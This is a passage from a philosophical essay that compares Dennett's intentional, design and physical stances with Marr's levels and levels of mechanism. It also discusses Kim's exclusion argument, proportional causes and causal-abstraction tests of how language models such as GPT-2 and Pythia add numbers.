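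This is very close to the intentional stance, and Newell thought that he and Dennett were describing exactly the same class of systems. He matched the intentional stance with the knowledge level, and what Dennett called the subpersonal stance, which covers the inner workings of an AI program, with the symbol level. Dennett later commented on Newell's proposal in *Is there an Autonomous 'Knowledge Level'?* (1986), and Newell commented on Dennett's in *The intentional stance and the knowledge level* (1988).

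Newell thought his levels differed from Dennett's in an important way, because his were real whereas Dennett's existed only for an observer. People can ignore everything about any object except its mass, but ignoring details does not turn every electrical circuit into a logic circuit, because only certain circuits behave in a way that fits that description.

The link to Marr comes from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who distinguished semantic, symbolic and biological levels. According to Kersten and colleagues, a psychologist could explain a poor score on a memory test at the semantic level by describing what the person failed to recall, or at the symbolic level by describing the limits of her memory store. The biological level covers the brain's activity and chemistry.

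Pylyshyn's semantic level resembles the intentional stance because it includes beliefs and desires. In *Marr's Three Levels*, McClamrock (1991) matches the semantic level with Marr's computational level, because explanations at both refer to things outside the system, such as numbers. These two comparisons show that the intentional stance and the computational level are the same only if "semantic" means the same thing in both. Referring to something outside the system does not require beliefs, since the digits in a cash register can stand for a price without the register believing anything about it.

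Some researchers also used the pairing as a method. Kirsh (1983) described a belief that cognitive research should start by treating a system as a rational being with knowledge and goals, and then infer what kind of control system could give it that knowledge and those goals.

### Why the pairing nearly works for a chess program

The pairing works quite well for a chess program. At Marr's computational level, the program computes strong moves in order to win, and an opponent who takes the intentional stance assumes the same. The program's instructions specify its algorithm, which she can follow from the design stance. The electrical activity in its circuits belongs to the implementation level, and she can predict it from the physical stance.

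This neat match owes a lot to how people build chess programs. They decide what the program should do, write a procedure for doing it, and run the procedure on general-purpose hardware that other people designed. Dennett (1994), in *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering*, observed that Marr's advice for studying the mind follows this engineering order. Natural selection did not start with a specification, so the parts of an organism may do several jobs at once and be much harder to sort into levels. It also helps that chess has an exact goal and that people usually treat the whole machine, rather than any part of it, as the player.

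Even so, the match is imperfect, because people can take the design stance towards transistors as well as programs. *The Intentional Stance*, a textbook account of Dennett's chess example, puts both the construction of the program and its implementation in hardware under the design stance. That stance therefore covers matters that belong to two of Marr's levels.

The intentional stance also matches the computational level only loosely. If a player leaves her queen as bait and a short-sighted chess program takes it, a prediction that the program will make the best move is wrong. But taking the queen is part of the function the program actually computes, and Marr wanted to describe that function.

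In other positions, the assumption of rationality does not narrow the prediction to one move. If two moves would each force checkmate, both are acceptable under Newell's rules, and an observer at the knowledge level cannot tell which one the program will play. A complete description of the function would give the move, or at least the probability of each. Newell considered several extra rules for breaking ties and weighing goals, but concluded that no principle of rationality could settle every case.

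### The three schemes compared

The three schemes differ on each of Craver's questions: what a scheme ranks, what makes one item higher than another, and what puts two items on the same level. The last three rows of the table list other differences that matter for pairing the schemes.

| Question | Stances | Marr's levels | Levels of mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the scheme rank? | Strategies for predicting a system | Questions about one computation | The activities of a whole and its components |
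| What makes one item higher? | It assumes more about the system, such as good design or rationality | It concerns the task more and the physical form less | It has the other as a component |
| What puts two items on the same level? | They make the same kind of assumption | They answer the same question | No general answer |
| How many levels are there? | Three, or four if the design stance is split | Three, or four in the 1976 version | As many as the mechanism has, and this may depend on how people divide it |
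| Does the ordering depend on an observer? | The assumptions fix the order, but the predictor chooses a stance that suits her purpose | The questions fix the order, but the investigator chooses which computation to study | Someone chooses the activity and how finely to divide it, and the facts then settle which parts contribute |
| What counts as failure? | A false prediction | A wrong account of the function, its purpose, the procedure or the physical form | Including a part that makes no difference, or leaving out one that does |

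The number of stances and the number of Marr's levels are fixed in advance, but the number of levels in a mechanism is not. Craver (2015), in *Mechanisms and Emergence*, accepts that there may be several equally correct ways to draw a mechanism's boundaries. If so, the mechanism would have no single correct number of levels.

Someone can also succeed by the standards of one scheme while failing by those of another. A shopkeeper who expects her register to total a bill correctly will predict its behavior well. She may still think that it adds in decimal when it adds in binary, a mistake at Marr's algorithmic level. She may also think that the fan does some of the adding, a mistake about the register's components.

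### A computation without a believer

Marr's theory of how people see edges is a good test of the pairing, because it is one of his own examples of a computational explanation. Harbecke (2020), in *The methodological role of mechanistic-computational models in cognitive science*, gives the function that Marr thought the retina computes:

f = ∇²G ∗ I

I is the image, which gives the brightness at each point. G blurs it slightly to remove small speckles, and ∇² measures how sharply the rate of change in brightness varies across the image. An edge lies where the result changes sign.

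For example, a row of six points might have brightness 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50. Leaving out the blurring, the calculation for each point with two neighbours adds the neighbours' brightness and subtracts twice the point's own. The third point gives 10 + 50 − 20 = 40, and the fourth gives 10 + 50 − 100 = −40. The second and fifth points give 0. The sign changes between the third and fourth points, where the dark area meets the bright one.

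The computational level also covers why the retina computes this function. In our surroundings, brightness usually changes suddenly at the edges of objects. Harbecke notes that if brightness changed at random, detecting sudden changes would not help find edges, and describing the retina as computing the function would be misleading.

This is a complete explanation at the computational level, with both a function and a reason for it, but it does not mention a rational agent. Assuming that the retina chooses rationally would add nothing, because the formula already gives an exact output for every image and the retina has no set of possible actions from which to choose the best. Dennett's definition would still allow us to say that the retina wants to find edges and believes that sudden changes in brightness mark them, if this helped someone predict what the retina does.

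### A prediction without an algorithm

Conversely, people can use the intentional stance successfully on a system without knowing whether it computes anything. The man at the restaurant predicts that his friend will come because she knows the way and promised to meet him. He has not specified a function that her brain computes, let alone a procedure. If scientists discovered that brains do not compute, his prediction would be just as reliable.

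Marr's computational level does not require an investigator to know the algorithm either, but it describes a system as processing information, which raises the question of how the system does so. In *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, Piccinini argues that we can describe what a neural system's inputs and outputs stand for whether or not the system computes one from the other. He thinks Marr's computational level amounts to this kind of description, so its name is misleading. If he is right, the computational level is closer to the intentional stance than its name suggests. But the retina would still be a counterexample to matching the two, because describing what its signals stand for does not make it a rational agent.

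### Believers inside believers

The intentional stance can apply at several levels of a hierarchy of mechanisms, not only at the top. A journalist may predict that a government will cut spending because it wants a smaller deficit, and that its health ministry will resist because it wants a larger budget. She takes the intentional stance towards both, although the ministry is part of the government. She could also take it towards the minister, who is part of the ministry.

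The design and physical stances are not tied to one level of mechanism either. An engineer can take the design stance towards a whole computer or a single transistor. She can also take the physical stance towards either, for example by working out its temperature from the laws of physics.

### Three questions about every part

Marr's questions can also apply at several levels of mechanism. Piccinini notes that a computer's processors contain arithmetic units and memory registers, which contain logic circuits, which contain logic gates. At each level, we can ask what a part computes, what procedure it follows and how its own parts carry out that procedure.

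For example, a chess program has to add up the scores of the pieces in a position. The table shows this task at each level, from the program down to a single gate.

| Part | What does it compute, and why? | By what procedure? | What carries this out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | A strong move, in order to win | It searches ahead and scores each position | The processor |
| Adder in the processor | The sum of two binary numbers, so that the program can total its scores | It adds the rightmost digits first and carries | Logic gates |
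| "Exclusive or" gate in the adder | 1 if exactly one input is 1, which gives the last digit when two binary digits are added | It checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1 | Transistors |

The adder is part of the chess program's implementation, but it also computes a function of its own. Its gates implement it, and each of them computes a function too. So we cannot tell which of Marr's levels something belongs to just from its place in the hierarchy of mechanisms. It is true that the adder is at the implementation level when we are explaining the program's moves, but saying so is misleading when we are explaining the adder itself.

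Piccinini thinks the same questions about function and implementation apply to the brain's systems, areas, networks and neurons, but he does not assume that all of them compute. Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski compared Marr's three levels with the nervous system's levels of organization, and Harbecke reports that they found the fit poor and confusing.

### Two changes in one step

McClamrock argues that the confusion arose because Marr combined two changes when he moved from one level to the next. One is finer decomposition, or breaking an activity into smaller ones. The other is the removal of context, or describing something by its own features rather than by its role in a larger system. In McClamrock's example, an air valve in a carburettor, the part of an older engine that mixes air with fuel, is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. Calling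 it simply a valve removes the context without dividing the valve into parts.

When Marr's account of the cash register moves from adding prices to adding columns of digits, it both breaks the addition into smaller steps and replaces prices and numbers with the symbols that stand for them.

McClamrock's best evidence that the two need not match is the difference between machine language and assembly language. Machine language is the list of raw numbers a processor works on. Assembly language replaces these numbers, almost one for one, with short labels for what each does at that point in the program.

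For example, a program for the 6502, a processor in some early home computers, might contain the numbers 169, 105, 105 and 20. In assembly language, these mean "load 105, then add 20". The first 105 is a quantity, but the second is the processor's code for "add". They are the same number and differ only in their place in the program. Translating the program into assembly language adds this context, but the items it describes are no larger or smaller than before.

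We can also divide an activity into smaller steps and keep its context. A shop manager might break "work out the bill" into "total the prices" and "take off the discount". She is still describing the steps in terms of shopping, without mentioning digits.

Moving down a level of mechanism involves only the first of these changes, from a whole to its parts. Moving from the intentional stance to the design stance often involves something like the second, because the predictor stops describing a system's states by what they are about. Moving down Marr's levels combines both changes, so one reader may see it as a change of stance and another as a move to smaller parts. This helps explain why both pairings seem natural but are inexact.

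McClamrock would keep Marr's questions but drop the claim that there are three levels. In his view, a system may have zero, one, or many nested algorithmic levels, and only research on that system can show how many. At each level, an investigator can ask what the procedure is, what its steps contribute to the larger system, and how its most basic operations work.

McClamrock argues that two kinds of change in two directions give only two further perspectives, not four. In his view, an algorithm already describes symbols without their context, so someone moving down from it has no more context to remove before dividing its steps. Someone moving up needs the context first, because she has to know what the steps are for before she can tell which to group together.

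McClamrock uses a debate from 1985 to show the practical problem with counting only three levels. The psychologists James McClelland and David Rumelhart proposed a model of memory made of many simple connected units. Donald Broadbent answered that ordinary psychological theories were already at the algorithmic level, so the network only showed how the brain implements them. McClelland and Rumelhart replied that their model was algorithmic, which made it a rival to his. Both sides assumed that there was only one algorithmic level, so they argued over whose model belonged there. McClamrock thinks a network could carry out the basic operations of a more traditional procedure, and both could be algorithms. Whether McClelland and Rumelhart's model was related to Broadbent's in that way would be a further question about memory.

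### Do Marr's levels apply to a whole person?

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez raises a different problem for the pairing. He claims that Marr's scheme suits only "modular" processes below the level of the person, a claim Jurjako (2025) examines in *How general are Marr's levels of analysis?* A module has one definite task and uses a limited range of information. For example, two lines of equal length can still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the part of vision that judges length does not use what she has learned.

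Marr's method needs a clear task from which to work out a function. Bermúdez argues that much of a person's thinking has no such task because it might draw on almost anything the person knows, as when she decides whether to transfer money to a friend. He adds that even if scientists succeeded in analyzing a few capacities of this kind, they could not extend the analysis to the whole mind.

If Bermúdez is right, the intentional stance and Marr's computational level usually apply to different things. People take the intentional stance mainly towards whole persons and animals, whereas Marr's questions would suit only some of their parts.

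Jurjako replies to the first argument that scientists already have useful computational models of non-modular thinking. Rational analysis supports his reply. Zednik, in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, explains that researchers using this method describe the problem a person faces, work out the best solution from probability theory, and compare it with what the person actually does. Human behaviour is often surprisingly close to the best solution. Critics point out that when it isn't close, researchers often change their description of the problem until it is. Still, the method identifies a function, and a reason for it, without assuming that a single module performs that function.

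Rational analysis is also the best case for pairing the computational level with the intentional stance, since it too starts by assuming that people do what is rational in their situation. But users of rational analysis chose to make this assumption, and Marr did not make it about the retina.

Jurjako uses active inference to answer Bermúdez's second argument. According to this theory, organisms perceive and act to reduce free energy, which is roughly a measure of how badly their model of the world fits what they sense. Jurjako argues that this gives the mind as a whole a single function, which researchers can then analyse at all three of Marr's levels. However, Marr's account of the cash register explained why it adds rather than multiplies, while a function that every organism shares is too general to explain by itself why one person saves her money and another spends it. Researchers would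 have to add what each person expects and prefers, and most of the disagreement about higher thinking begins with those expectations and preferences.

### Levels of description and levels in the world

Kersten, West and Brook compare accounts of levels along two axes. The first separates levels of description from levels of things in the world. The second shows what people use the levels for, from guiding an investigation to describing how the mind is organized.

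Marr and Newell differ on both axes of the map, and Pylyshyn and the philosopher William Bechtel fall between them. Pylyshyn sorted descriptions but drew conclusions from them about the structure of the mind. Bechtel sorts real components but treats their division into levels as part of a strategy for explaining a particular mechanism.

Kersten and colleagues do not place Dennett on their map, but his stances would fall close to Marr's corner, because they are strategies that people use as tools. This casts doubt on the best evidence for the pairing. Newell's knowledge level resembles the intentional stance in content, but Newell offered it as a scientific hypothesis about computers and minds that could turn out to be false. A stance is not true or false in this way, and people would stop using one that never helped them to predict anything.

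The map doesn't separate Dennett's stances from Marr's levels, because both classify ways of studying a system. They differ in that Dennett's aim is to predict the system, while Marr's is to understand it.

### Marr's upper levels as unfinished mechanisms

Some philosophers think that Marr's levels and levels of mechanism are much closer than these contrasts suggest. Piccinini and Craver view Marr's upper levels as sketches of a mechanism. They base this view on a 2011 argument about functional analysis, which divides a capacity into simpler ones. They argued that such an analysis leaves out some of the mechanism's structure and becomes an ordinary mechanistic explanation once researchers add the missing structure.

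The way a language model adds two numbers shows why this view is attractive. We learn something about how the model works from an explanation in terms of rotating dials alone, but researchers learned more when they found which layers build the answer. It would be odd to treat that finding as the start of an unrelated explanation.

If models of the mind are sketches of mechanisms, their elements should correspond to something in the mechanism. Zednik discusses a possible exception, a 1992 model of how people recognize objects. Its links transmit signals at infinite speed, which nothing in a brain can do. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf argues that the modellers did not clearly intend to replace these links with anything more realistic, because the links let them study the effect of cells firing together separately from other influences. Zednik answers that researchers will need more realistic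 elements to explain details such as reaction times. This expectation is reasonable, but it does not show that the model explains nothing with the unrealistic links.

Zednik goes further and rewrites Marr's levels as questions about a mechanism: what it does and why (computational), how it does it (algorithmic), and where in the mechanism each operation happens (implementation). In a cash register, for example, adding the pence column is an operation, and its location is the circuit that performs it.

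This gives another reply to critics who think a full description of the hardware makes the algorithmic level unnecessary. In Zednik's view, the two levels provide different information, because the algorithmic level describes operations and the hardware level identifies the parts that perform them.

His proposal also shows where the two schemes correspond. Totalling the bill is the activity of the whole register. Adding the pence column is a component of that activity, so it is one level of mechanism lower, as is the circuit that does it. Marr's algorithmic and implementation levels therefore fall at the same level of mechanism. This is compatible with Craver's point that the procedure is not a part of the addition, because the complete procedure is the same activity as the addition, described in more detail, and only its separate steps are components.

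### Using both schemes together

Harbecke combines Marr's levels with levels of mechanism and keeps both in full. He argues that a satisfactory explanation of a cognitive system must describe several levels of mechanism and give a computational and algorithmic account at more than one of them. When people choose between options, for example, scientists can study the brain regions involved, the networks of cells within those regions, and individual cells. Harbecke thinks they should ask at several of these levels what information the system processes, and match each part of the computation to particular components and activities.

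He defends this by showing what each scheme lacks alone. A doctor who has only Marr's formula for edges and a rough map of the visual areas cannot predict how a drug or a genetic defect will affect sight. She also needs to know how the light-sensitive cells work. But she could not learn from a full account of those cells and their connections that the system finds edges, or which of the retina's many outputs matter for finding them.

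*Marr's computational level and delineating phenomena* gives a further reason to combine the schemes. Biologists have to decide what a mechanism is supposed to explain before they look for its parts. When a nerve cell fires, for example, the electrical charge across its membrane changes and the amount of sodium inside it rises. Both are measurable, but biologists set out to explain only the change in charge. The paper argues that Marr's computational level helps to show how scientists can make this kind of choice.

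The combination does not merge the two schemes, and Harbecke does not intend it to. In Craver's scheme, the organized activities of the components determine what the whole mechanism does, whereas in Marr's, the physical processes inside a system do not alone determine what it computes. If someone moved a retina to the world of random brightness but gave it the same patterns of light, every cell would behave as before and the mechanism would be unchanged. But the retina would no longer detect edges, because the places it marked would no longer be edges.

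Piccinini disagrees with Harbecke about this. He thinks that what a system computes depends on its mechanism, including the mechanism's effects on its immediate surroundings, and not on what its states represent. If he is right, the retina computes the same function in both worlds, and only the function's usefulness changes. Scientists would still need to look beyond the retina to answer Marr's question about why it computes that function.

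Marr's levels and levels of mechanism also differ in how far down they go. Harbecke thinks it implausible that explaining a mind requires a computational account of every molecule and atom, but he leaves open where such accounts should stop. In the retina, biologists can continue from cells to the channels in their membranes, and then to the ions that flow through those channels. Each flow of ions may be a component of a cell's response, but there may be no good answer to what a single ion computes and why.

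## When explanations of different kinds can both be true

Explanations at different levels can contradict each other. Suppose one engineer says that a cash register totals every bill correctly, and another says that it adds each column of digits but never carries. The first claim belongs to Marr's computational level and the second to his algorithmic level. They cannot both be true, because the procedure the second engineer describes gives 55 for 27 + 38 instead of 65.

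Whether two explanations can both be true depends on conditions that differ for stances, Marr's levels and levels of mechanism. Being at different levels does not guarantee that two explanations are compatible.

### Stances: strategies and predictions

People can use two stances without being inconsistent, but the stances can still give conflicting predictions, as they did when the chess player left her queen as bait.

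Predictions that give only probabilities are easier to combine. Suppose 90 per cent of all chess programs would leave the queen alone, but only 5 per cent of those that search two moves ahead would. A player who knows only that her opponent is a chess program is right to say 90 per cent, and one who has read the program and seen that it searches two moves ahead is right to say 5 per cent. Both figures are accurate because they describe different groups of programs. But anyone betting on this game should use the second, because it is based on more information.

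When two stances give the same prediction, we learn little about what is inside the system. Ruth and Sally, for example, behaved alike but ran on different processes. Povich and Craver point out that people can often use correlations to predict a system without explaining it, as doctors do when they forecast an illness. People can even predict a part from the whole. If a bill comes to £12 and the first two items cost £9, the third must have cost £3, but the total does not explain that price.

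### Marr's levels: the procedure must compute the function

At Marr's levels, two explanations are compatible only if they fit together in detail. First, the procedure must give the output that the function requires for every input. An addition procedure that never carries gives the right answer for 3,025 of the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, so an engineer who tried only 12 + 34 and 20 + 15 would not notice the conflict.

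Once we fix what the symbols stand for, a procedure computes one function, but many procedures can compute the same function. Anyone who accepts a claim about the function must therefore reject every procedure that computes a different function. People who treat the computational level as an idealized competence can avoid this by calling the mismatches errors. To keep their claim testable, they need to say in advance how many errors they would accept.

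The second condition is that the machine carries out the algorithm. A simple definition of this uses a translation, τ, which assigns a state of the algorithm to each state of the machine. If the machine goes from state s to state s′, the algorithm must go from τ(s) to τ(s′).

This definition is too easy to satisfy. A rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different state every second, so someone could label the first state "3", the second "9" and the third "12", and claim that the rock is adding 3 to 9. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the best-known argument of this kind. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts how such "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that the definition needed to be stricter. The labels do not show what the rock would have done if the first number had been 4, whereas a real adding machine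 would have given a different total.

### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction makes this requirement exact. It treats the network and the algorithm as causal models, which consist of variables and rules for working out each variable from others. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the model run as usual. The condition that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give can be written like this:

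τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

Here ω turns an intervention on the network into the matching intervention on the algorithm. Researchers must get the same result whether they intervene on the network and then translate, or translate first and then intervene on the algorithm.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The researchers hypothesize that it adds the first two to get a partial sum, then adds the third. To show how the test works, we can use a made-up network with two internal units. The first unit is ten times the sum of the first two numbers, and the second is five times the third number. The output is a tenth of the first unit plus a fifth of the second. To translate the units into the terms of the hypothesis, we divide the first by 10 to get the partial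 sum and the second by 5 to get the third number.

| Input | Network: first unit, second unit, output | Algorithm: partial sum, third number, total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 30, 15, 6 | 3, 3, 6 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 90, 30, 15 | 9, 6, 15 |
| 1, 2, 3, with the first unit or partial sum taken from 4, 5, 6 | 90, 15, 12 | 9, 3, 12 |

In the test in the last row, copying 90 into the network's first unit changes its output to 12, and copying 9 into the algorithm's partial sum changes its total to 12, so the two results agree.

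One swap is not enough to show that the network carries out the algorithm. A network that first added the second and third numbers would also give 12 if its partial sum were copied from 4, 5, 6, because 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. Copying from 4, 5, 9 instead would distinguish the two hypotheses, since the first predicts 12 and the other 15. For numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs to test. If every swap of the partial sum and of the third number gives the predicted answer, the network carries out the algorithm in this sense.

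*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the general condition does not require each of the algorithm's variables to have its own place in the network. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, requires a separate group of units for each variable, though some units may be left over. The imaginary network meets the stricter condition too, with one unit for each of the algorithm's two intermediate variables.

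Real networks may match an algorithm only partly. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 Small until it could perfectly add three numbers from 1 to 10. They tested several hypotheses at each of its 12 layers, measuring how often a swap produced the answer the hypothesis predicted. Up to layer 4, the network kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 it had finished adding them.

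In between, the sum of the first two numbers matched better than the sum of any other pair, but not perfectly. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the same layer holds different quantities for different inputs, and suggest combining several algorithms into one that computes the answer differently for each group of inputs. The explanation "it adds the first two numbers and then the third" is partly true of this network, and the proportion of successful swaps measures how true it is.

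They also tested the hypothesis that the part of the layer they swapped held everything needed for the final total. This hypothesis matched the network perfectly at every layer, but it doesn't specify the steps leading to that total. A hypothesis that rules out so little about a procedure is easy to reconcile with the network.

### How much freedom should the translation have?

Suppose a network keeps the three numbers in three separate units and adds them all at the last step. A researcher describes the network's state before that step with three new variables: the sum of the first two numbers, the second number and the third number. For the input 1, 2, 3, their values are 3, 2 and 3.

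She replaces the first variable with 9, its value for the inputs 4, 5, 6. To put the new state back into the network, she has to set the first unit to 9 − 2 = 7, and the network outputs 7 + 2 + 3 = 12. The two-step algorithm predicts the same output, and the two also agree for every other pair of inputs. But the network never adds the first two numbers separately, because the researcher did that when she translated its state.

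Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how far this problem goes. They prove that if there is no limit on the translation, except that it must be reversible within each layer, any network that meets certain conditions matches any algorithm for the same task. The conditions are:

- The network solves the task.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
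- For every possible output, each layer has some state that would produce it.
- The algorithm's steps can be laid out in order along the network's layers.
- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite pieces of text can.

Roughly, if a layer still contains the whole input, a complicated enough translation can recover the input and do the algorithm's calculations itself. After each swap, it can produce a state of the layer that leads to the right answer. The match is then no evidence about how the network solves the task.

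Their experiments went further than the proof by finding matches in networks that could not do the task. They tested four Pythia language models on sentences about two people, such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm uses the order of the names to choose between them. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet with a flexible translation, the algorithm matched all four perfectly before training, when their weights were random.

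One remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as linear ones, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of the units' activity. With linear translations, the largest Pythia model came close to a perfect match only once it was fully trained. But this restriction is justified only if networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they do not always. A researcher who allows only linear translations may therefore miss a procedure that the network uses, but allowing any translation risks finding a procedure that is not there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose an intermediate restriction.

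Another safeguard is to test the translation on new inputs, since one that works only for the inputs used to find it is like the labels on the rock. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names to find the translation and a different set to test it, the match was poor. Geiger, Harding and Icard also think that generalization and prediction are the best way to approach the question of which translations to allow.

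Linear translations can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly follows "the key" with "is" and "the keys" with "are". One extra unit records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but nothing else in the network uses it. Say this unit is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and another unit, which controls the verb, is −1 for a singular subject.

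A researcher treats the diagonal between these two units as a single feature. Copying this feature from a sentence about a woman into one about a man splits the difference of 6 equally between the units. The verb unit rises from −1 to 2, and the network writes "are". It looks as if the subject's gender controls the verb, although the gender unit has no effect without the intervention. In this simple case, testing the network on ordinary sentences would reveal the mistake, because it still writes "is" after "the woman next to the counter".

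They used linear translations to find features of this kind in pretrained language models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a match under interventions is necessary but not sufficient. So anyone who wants to show that a procedural description and a network description are both true should also limit the translation in advance, test it on new inputs and check that the network uses the proposed path in normal operation.

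### Mechanisms: the parts must be enough

An explanation of a whole and an explanation of one of its parts usually answer different questions. "Why did the worm back away?" is about the whole animal, while "Why did this neuron fire?" is about one component. The answers rarely compete, but they constrain each other because the components together have to produce what the whole does.

Suppose a physiologist finds that a patient's heart pumps 70 millilitres of blood with each beat and beats 70 times a minute, which comes to 4.9 litres a minute. If a colleague measures 8 litres a minute in the same patient at the same time, at least one of them has made a mistake, even if one was studying the heart's contractions and the other the whole circulation.

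Povich and Craver illustrate this requirement with a mousetrap. Once something has pressed the trigger, the catch has slid and the bar has swung, the trap has fired, and nothing more has to happen. If a set of traps had the same parts moving in the same way under the same conditions, it would make no sense for only 30 per cent of them to fire.

They add that if researchers cannot explain some feature of the whole from what they know of its parts, organization and surroundings, this is a warning that their understanding is incomplete. Hodgkin and Huxley could explain the shape of a nerve impulse in this way, because they calculated it from the concentrations of charged particles, the behaviour of the channels in the membrane and the laws of electrical circuits. The trace of how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of Texas was only a partial explanation, because it included errors that the features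 did not explain.

But success in such a calculation does not prove that an explanation is right. Povich and Craver recall an example from the philosopher Carl Hempel. Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, follows logically from Boyle's law combined with Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but Kepler's laws do not help explain the gas's behaviour. An account can include enough to derive the behaviour of the whole and still include irrelevant details.

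### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a different worry about having several explanations. Even if a higher-level description is true, the lower-level causes may leave it nothing to explain. Suppose Ana reaches for a glass because she wants a drink. Kim's argument, known as the exclusion argument, can be put in four steps:

1. A state of Ana's brain realizes her wish for a drink.
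2. That brain state is enough to make her arm move.
3. An event does not have two separate sufficient causes, except in rare cases such as two marksmen hitting a target at the same moment.
4. The wish is not the same thing as the brain state, because a different brain state could realize the same wish.

If all four are true, Ana's wish does not make her arm move. Kim aimed the argument at philosophers who say that mental states depend on physical states without being identical to them. He thought they should accept either that mental states are identical to physical states or that mental states do nothing.

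The same argument seems to apply to a cash register. If the switching of its transistors is enough to produce a total of £12, the carrying procedure appears to have no effect. Critics objected that the argument would leave biology and every other science above basic physics without causes.

Kim answered in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) by distinguishing levels from orders. Levels relate wholes to their parts, and wholes can do things that their parts cannot. In a passage that Craver quotes, Kim points out that a ten-kilogram table has effects that none of its parts has, because none of them weighs ten kilograms. The causal powers of the parts therefore do not make the table's redundant.

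Orders relate different properties of the same thing. A sleeping pill has the property of containing a certain chemical and the property of containing something that makes people sleep. The first property realizes the second, and both belong to the whole pill. Kim thought the exclusion argument applies here, because the chemical seems to cause everything the second property might cause.

In Kim's terms, levels of mechanism are levels, but Marr's levels are much closer to orders, since the hardware and the algorithm both describe the whole register. The exclusion argument therefore threatens the claim that the register printed £12 both because it carried a digit and because all its transistors switched as they did, but not the claim that the register totals the bill while one of its transistors switches.

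The distinction does not completely protect wholes from the argument, because all the parts together, in their actual arrangement, make up the whole. One answer is that the behaviour of the whole is identical to the organized activity of its parts, so there is only one cause and nothing to exclude. Povich and Craver are cautious about this identity, because if someone loses a rook during a game of chess and replaces it with a biscuit, it is still the same rook but not the same piece of plastic. They prefer to say that the parts and their activities "exhaustively constitute" what the whole does.

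### Proportional causes

Stephen Yablo replied to this kind of argument in "Mental Causation" (1992). He imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. Someone shows it a scarlet triangle and it pecks. The triangle's scarlet color is enough to make the pigeon peck, and so is its redness. Redness seems the better explanation, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle but not at a blue one. Yablo called a cause proportional to its effect if it includes what the effect depends on and leaves out what makes no difference.

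James Woodward, whose theory of interventions underlies the dispute about fat-handedness, similarly recommends describing a cause so that changes in it match changes in the effect. Suppose the inputs in the three-number sum are 4, 5 and 3. Changing the first two numbers to 3 and 6 leaves the total at 12, but changing their sum to 10 makes it 13. "The partial sum was 9" is therefore a more proportional description of the cause than "the first two numbers were 4 and 5".

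Povich and Craver use a similar test for neurons. When an impulse reaches the end of a neuron, the cell releases a chemical signal. The impulse makes a large difference to whether this happens because it raises the voltage across the membrane. The exact position of each charged particle matters only if it affects the voltage, and many different arrangements would lead to the same release.

Proportionality does not always favour the higher-level explanation. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at scarlet, "scarlet" would be the proportional cause. Similarly, an explanation of why a Pizza network with only one dial fails on numbers opposite each other has to mention the network's procedure. Saying that the network does modular addition doesn't explain the failure, because a Clock network does modular addition too.

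Proportionality also does not show that both explanations give a cause of the same effect. Christian List and Peter Menzies argued in 2009 that if a cause has to make a difference, a higher-level cause can sometimes exclude a lower-level one. The pigeon would still have pecked if the triangle had been another shade of red, so the fact that it was scarlet made no difference to the peck. But that fact would explain why a camera recorded that exact shade. Two causal explanations are easiest to combine when they explain different effects, or different aspects of one effect.

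Kim could answer that this changes the subject. He thought of a cause as something that produces its effect, and a scarlet surface seems to be what produces the signal in the pigeon's eye. The reply from proportionality works best if causes are difference-makers, as Woodward understands them. It is more convincing as a defence of higher-level explanations than as an account of what physically produces what, because people who ask why something happened usually want to know what would have made it turn out differently.

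### List's single framework

List's "Levels" (2019) makes the strongest case for treating many kinds of level as a single kind. On his account, each level has a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be at that level of description. A supervenience map assigns exactly one higher-level world to each lower-level world. Several lower-level worlds may map to the same higher-level world, but nothing can differ at the higher level unless something differs at the lower level.

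List adds three rules. Every level has a map to itself that changes nothing. Two maps in a row combine into one, so if chemistry determines biology and biology determines ecology, chemistry determines ecology. And there is at most one map from any level to another. The levels need not form a single ladder, because two of them may have no map in either direction.

The three-number sum fits the framework well. If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 worlds at the level of the three inputs, 190 at the level of the partial sum and the third number, and 28 at the level of the total. The first map takes (4, 5, 3) to (9, 3), and the second takes (9, 3) to 12.

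Given these maps, two descriptions at different levels can both be true if at least one lower-level world fits the lower-level description and maps to a world that fits the higher-level one. "The first two numbers are 4 and 5" is compatible with "the total is 12", because the third number could be 3. If the first two numbers were 7 and 6, the total would be at least 13, so that description is incompatible with a total of 12. In List's framework, then, descriptions at different levels can conflict.

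It can also show that two seemingly contradictory claims are compatible. List has argued that the future may be fixed at a lower level and open at a higher one. The exact speed and spin of a tossed coin may determine how it will land. But at the higher level, where we describe it only as "a tossed coin", it could land either way, because that description fits many combinations of speed and spin that lead to different results. "It had to land heads" and "it could have landed tails" can both be true if each is about what is possible at its own level.

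### What supervenience leaves out

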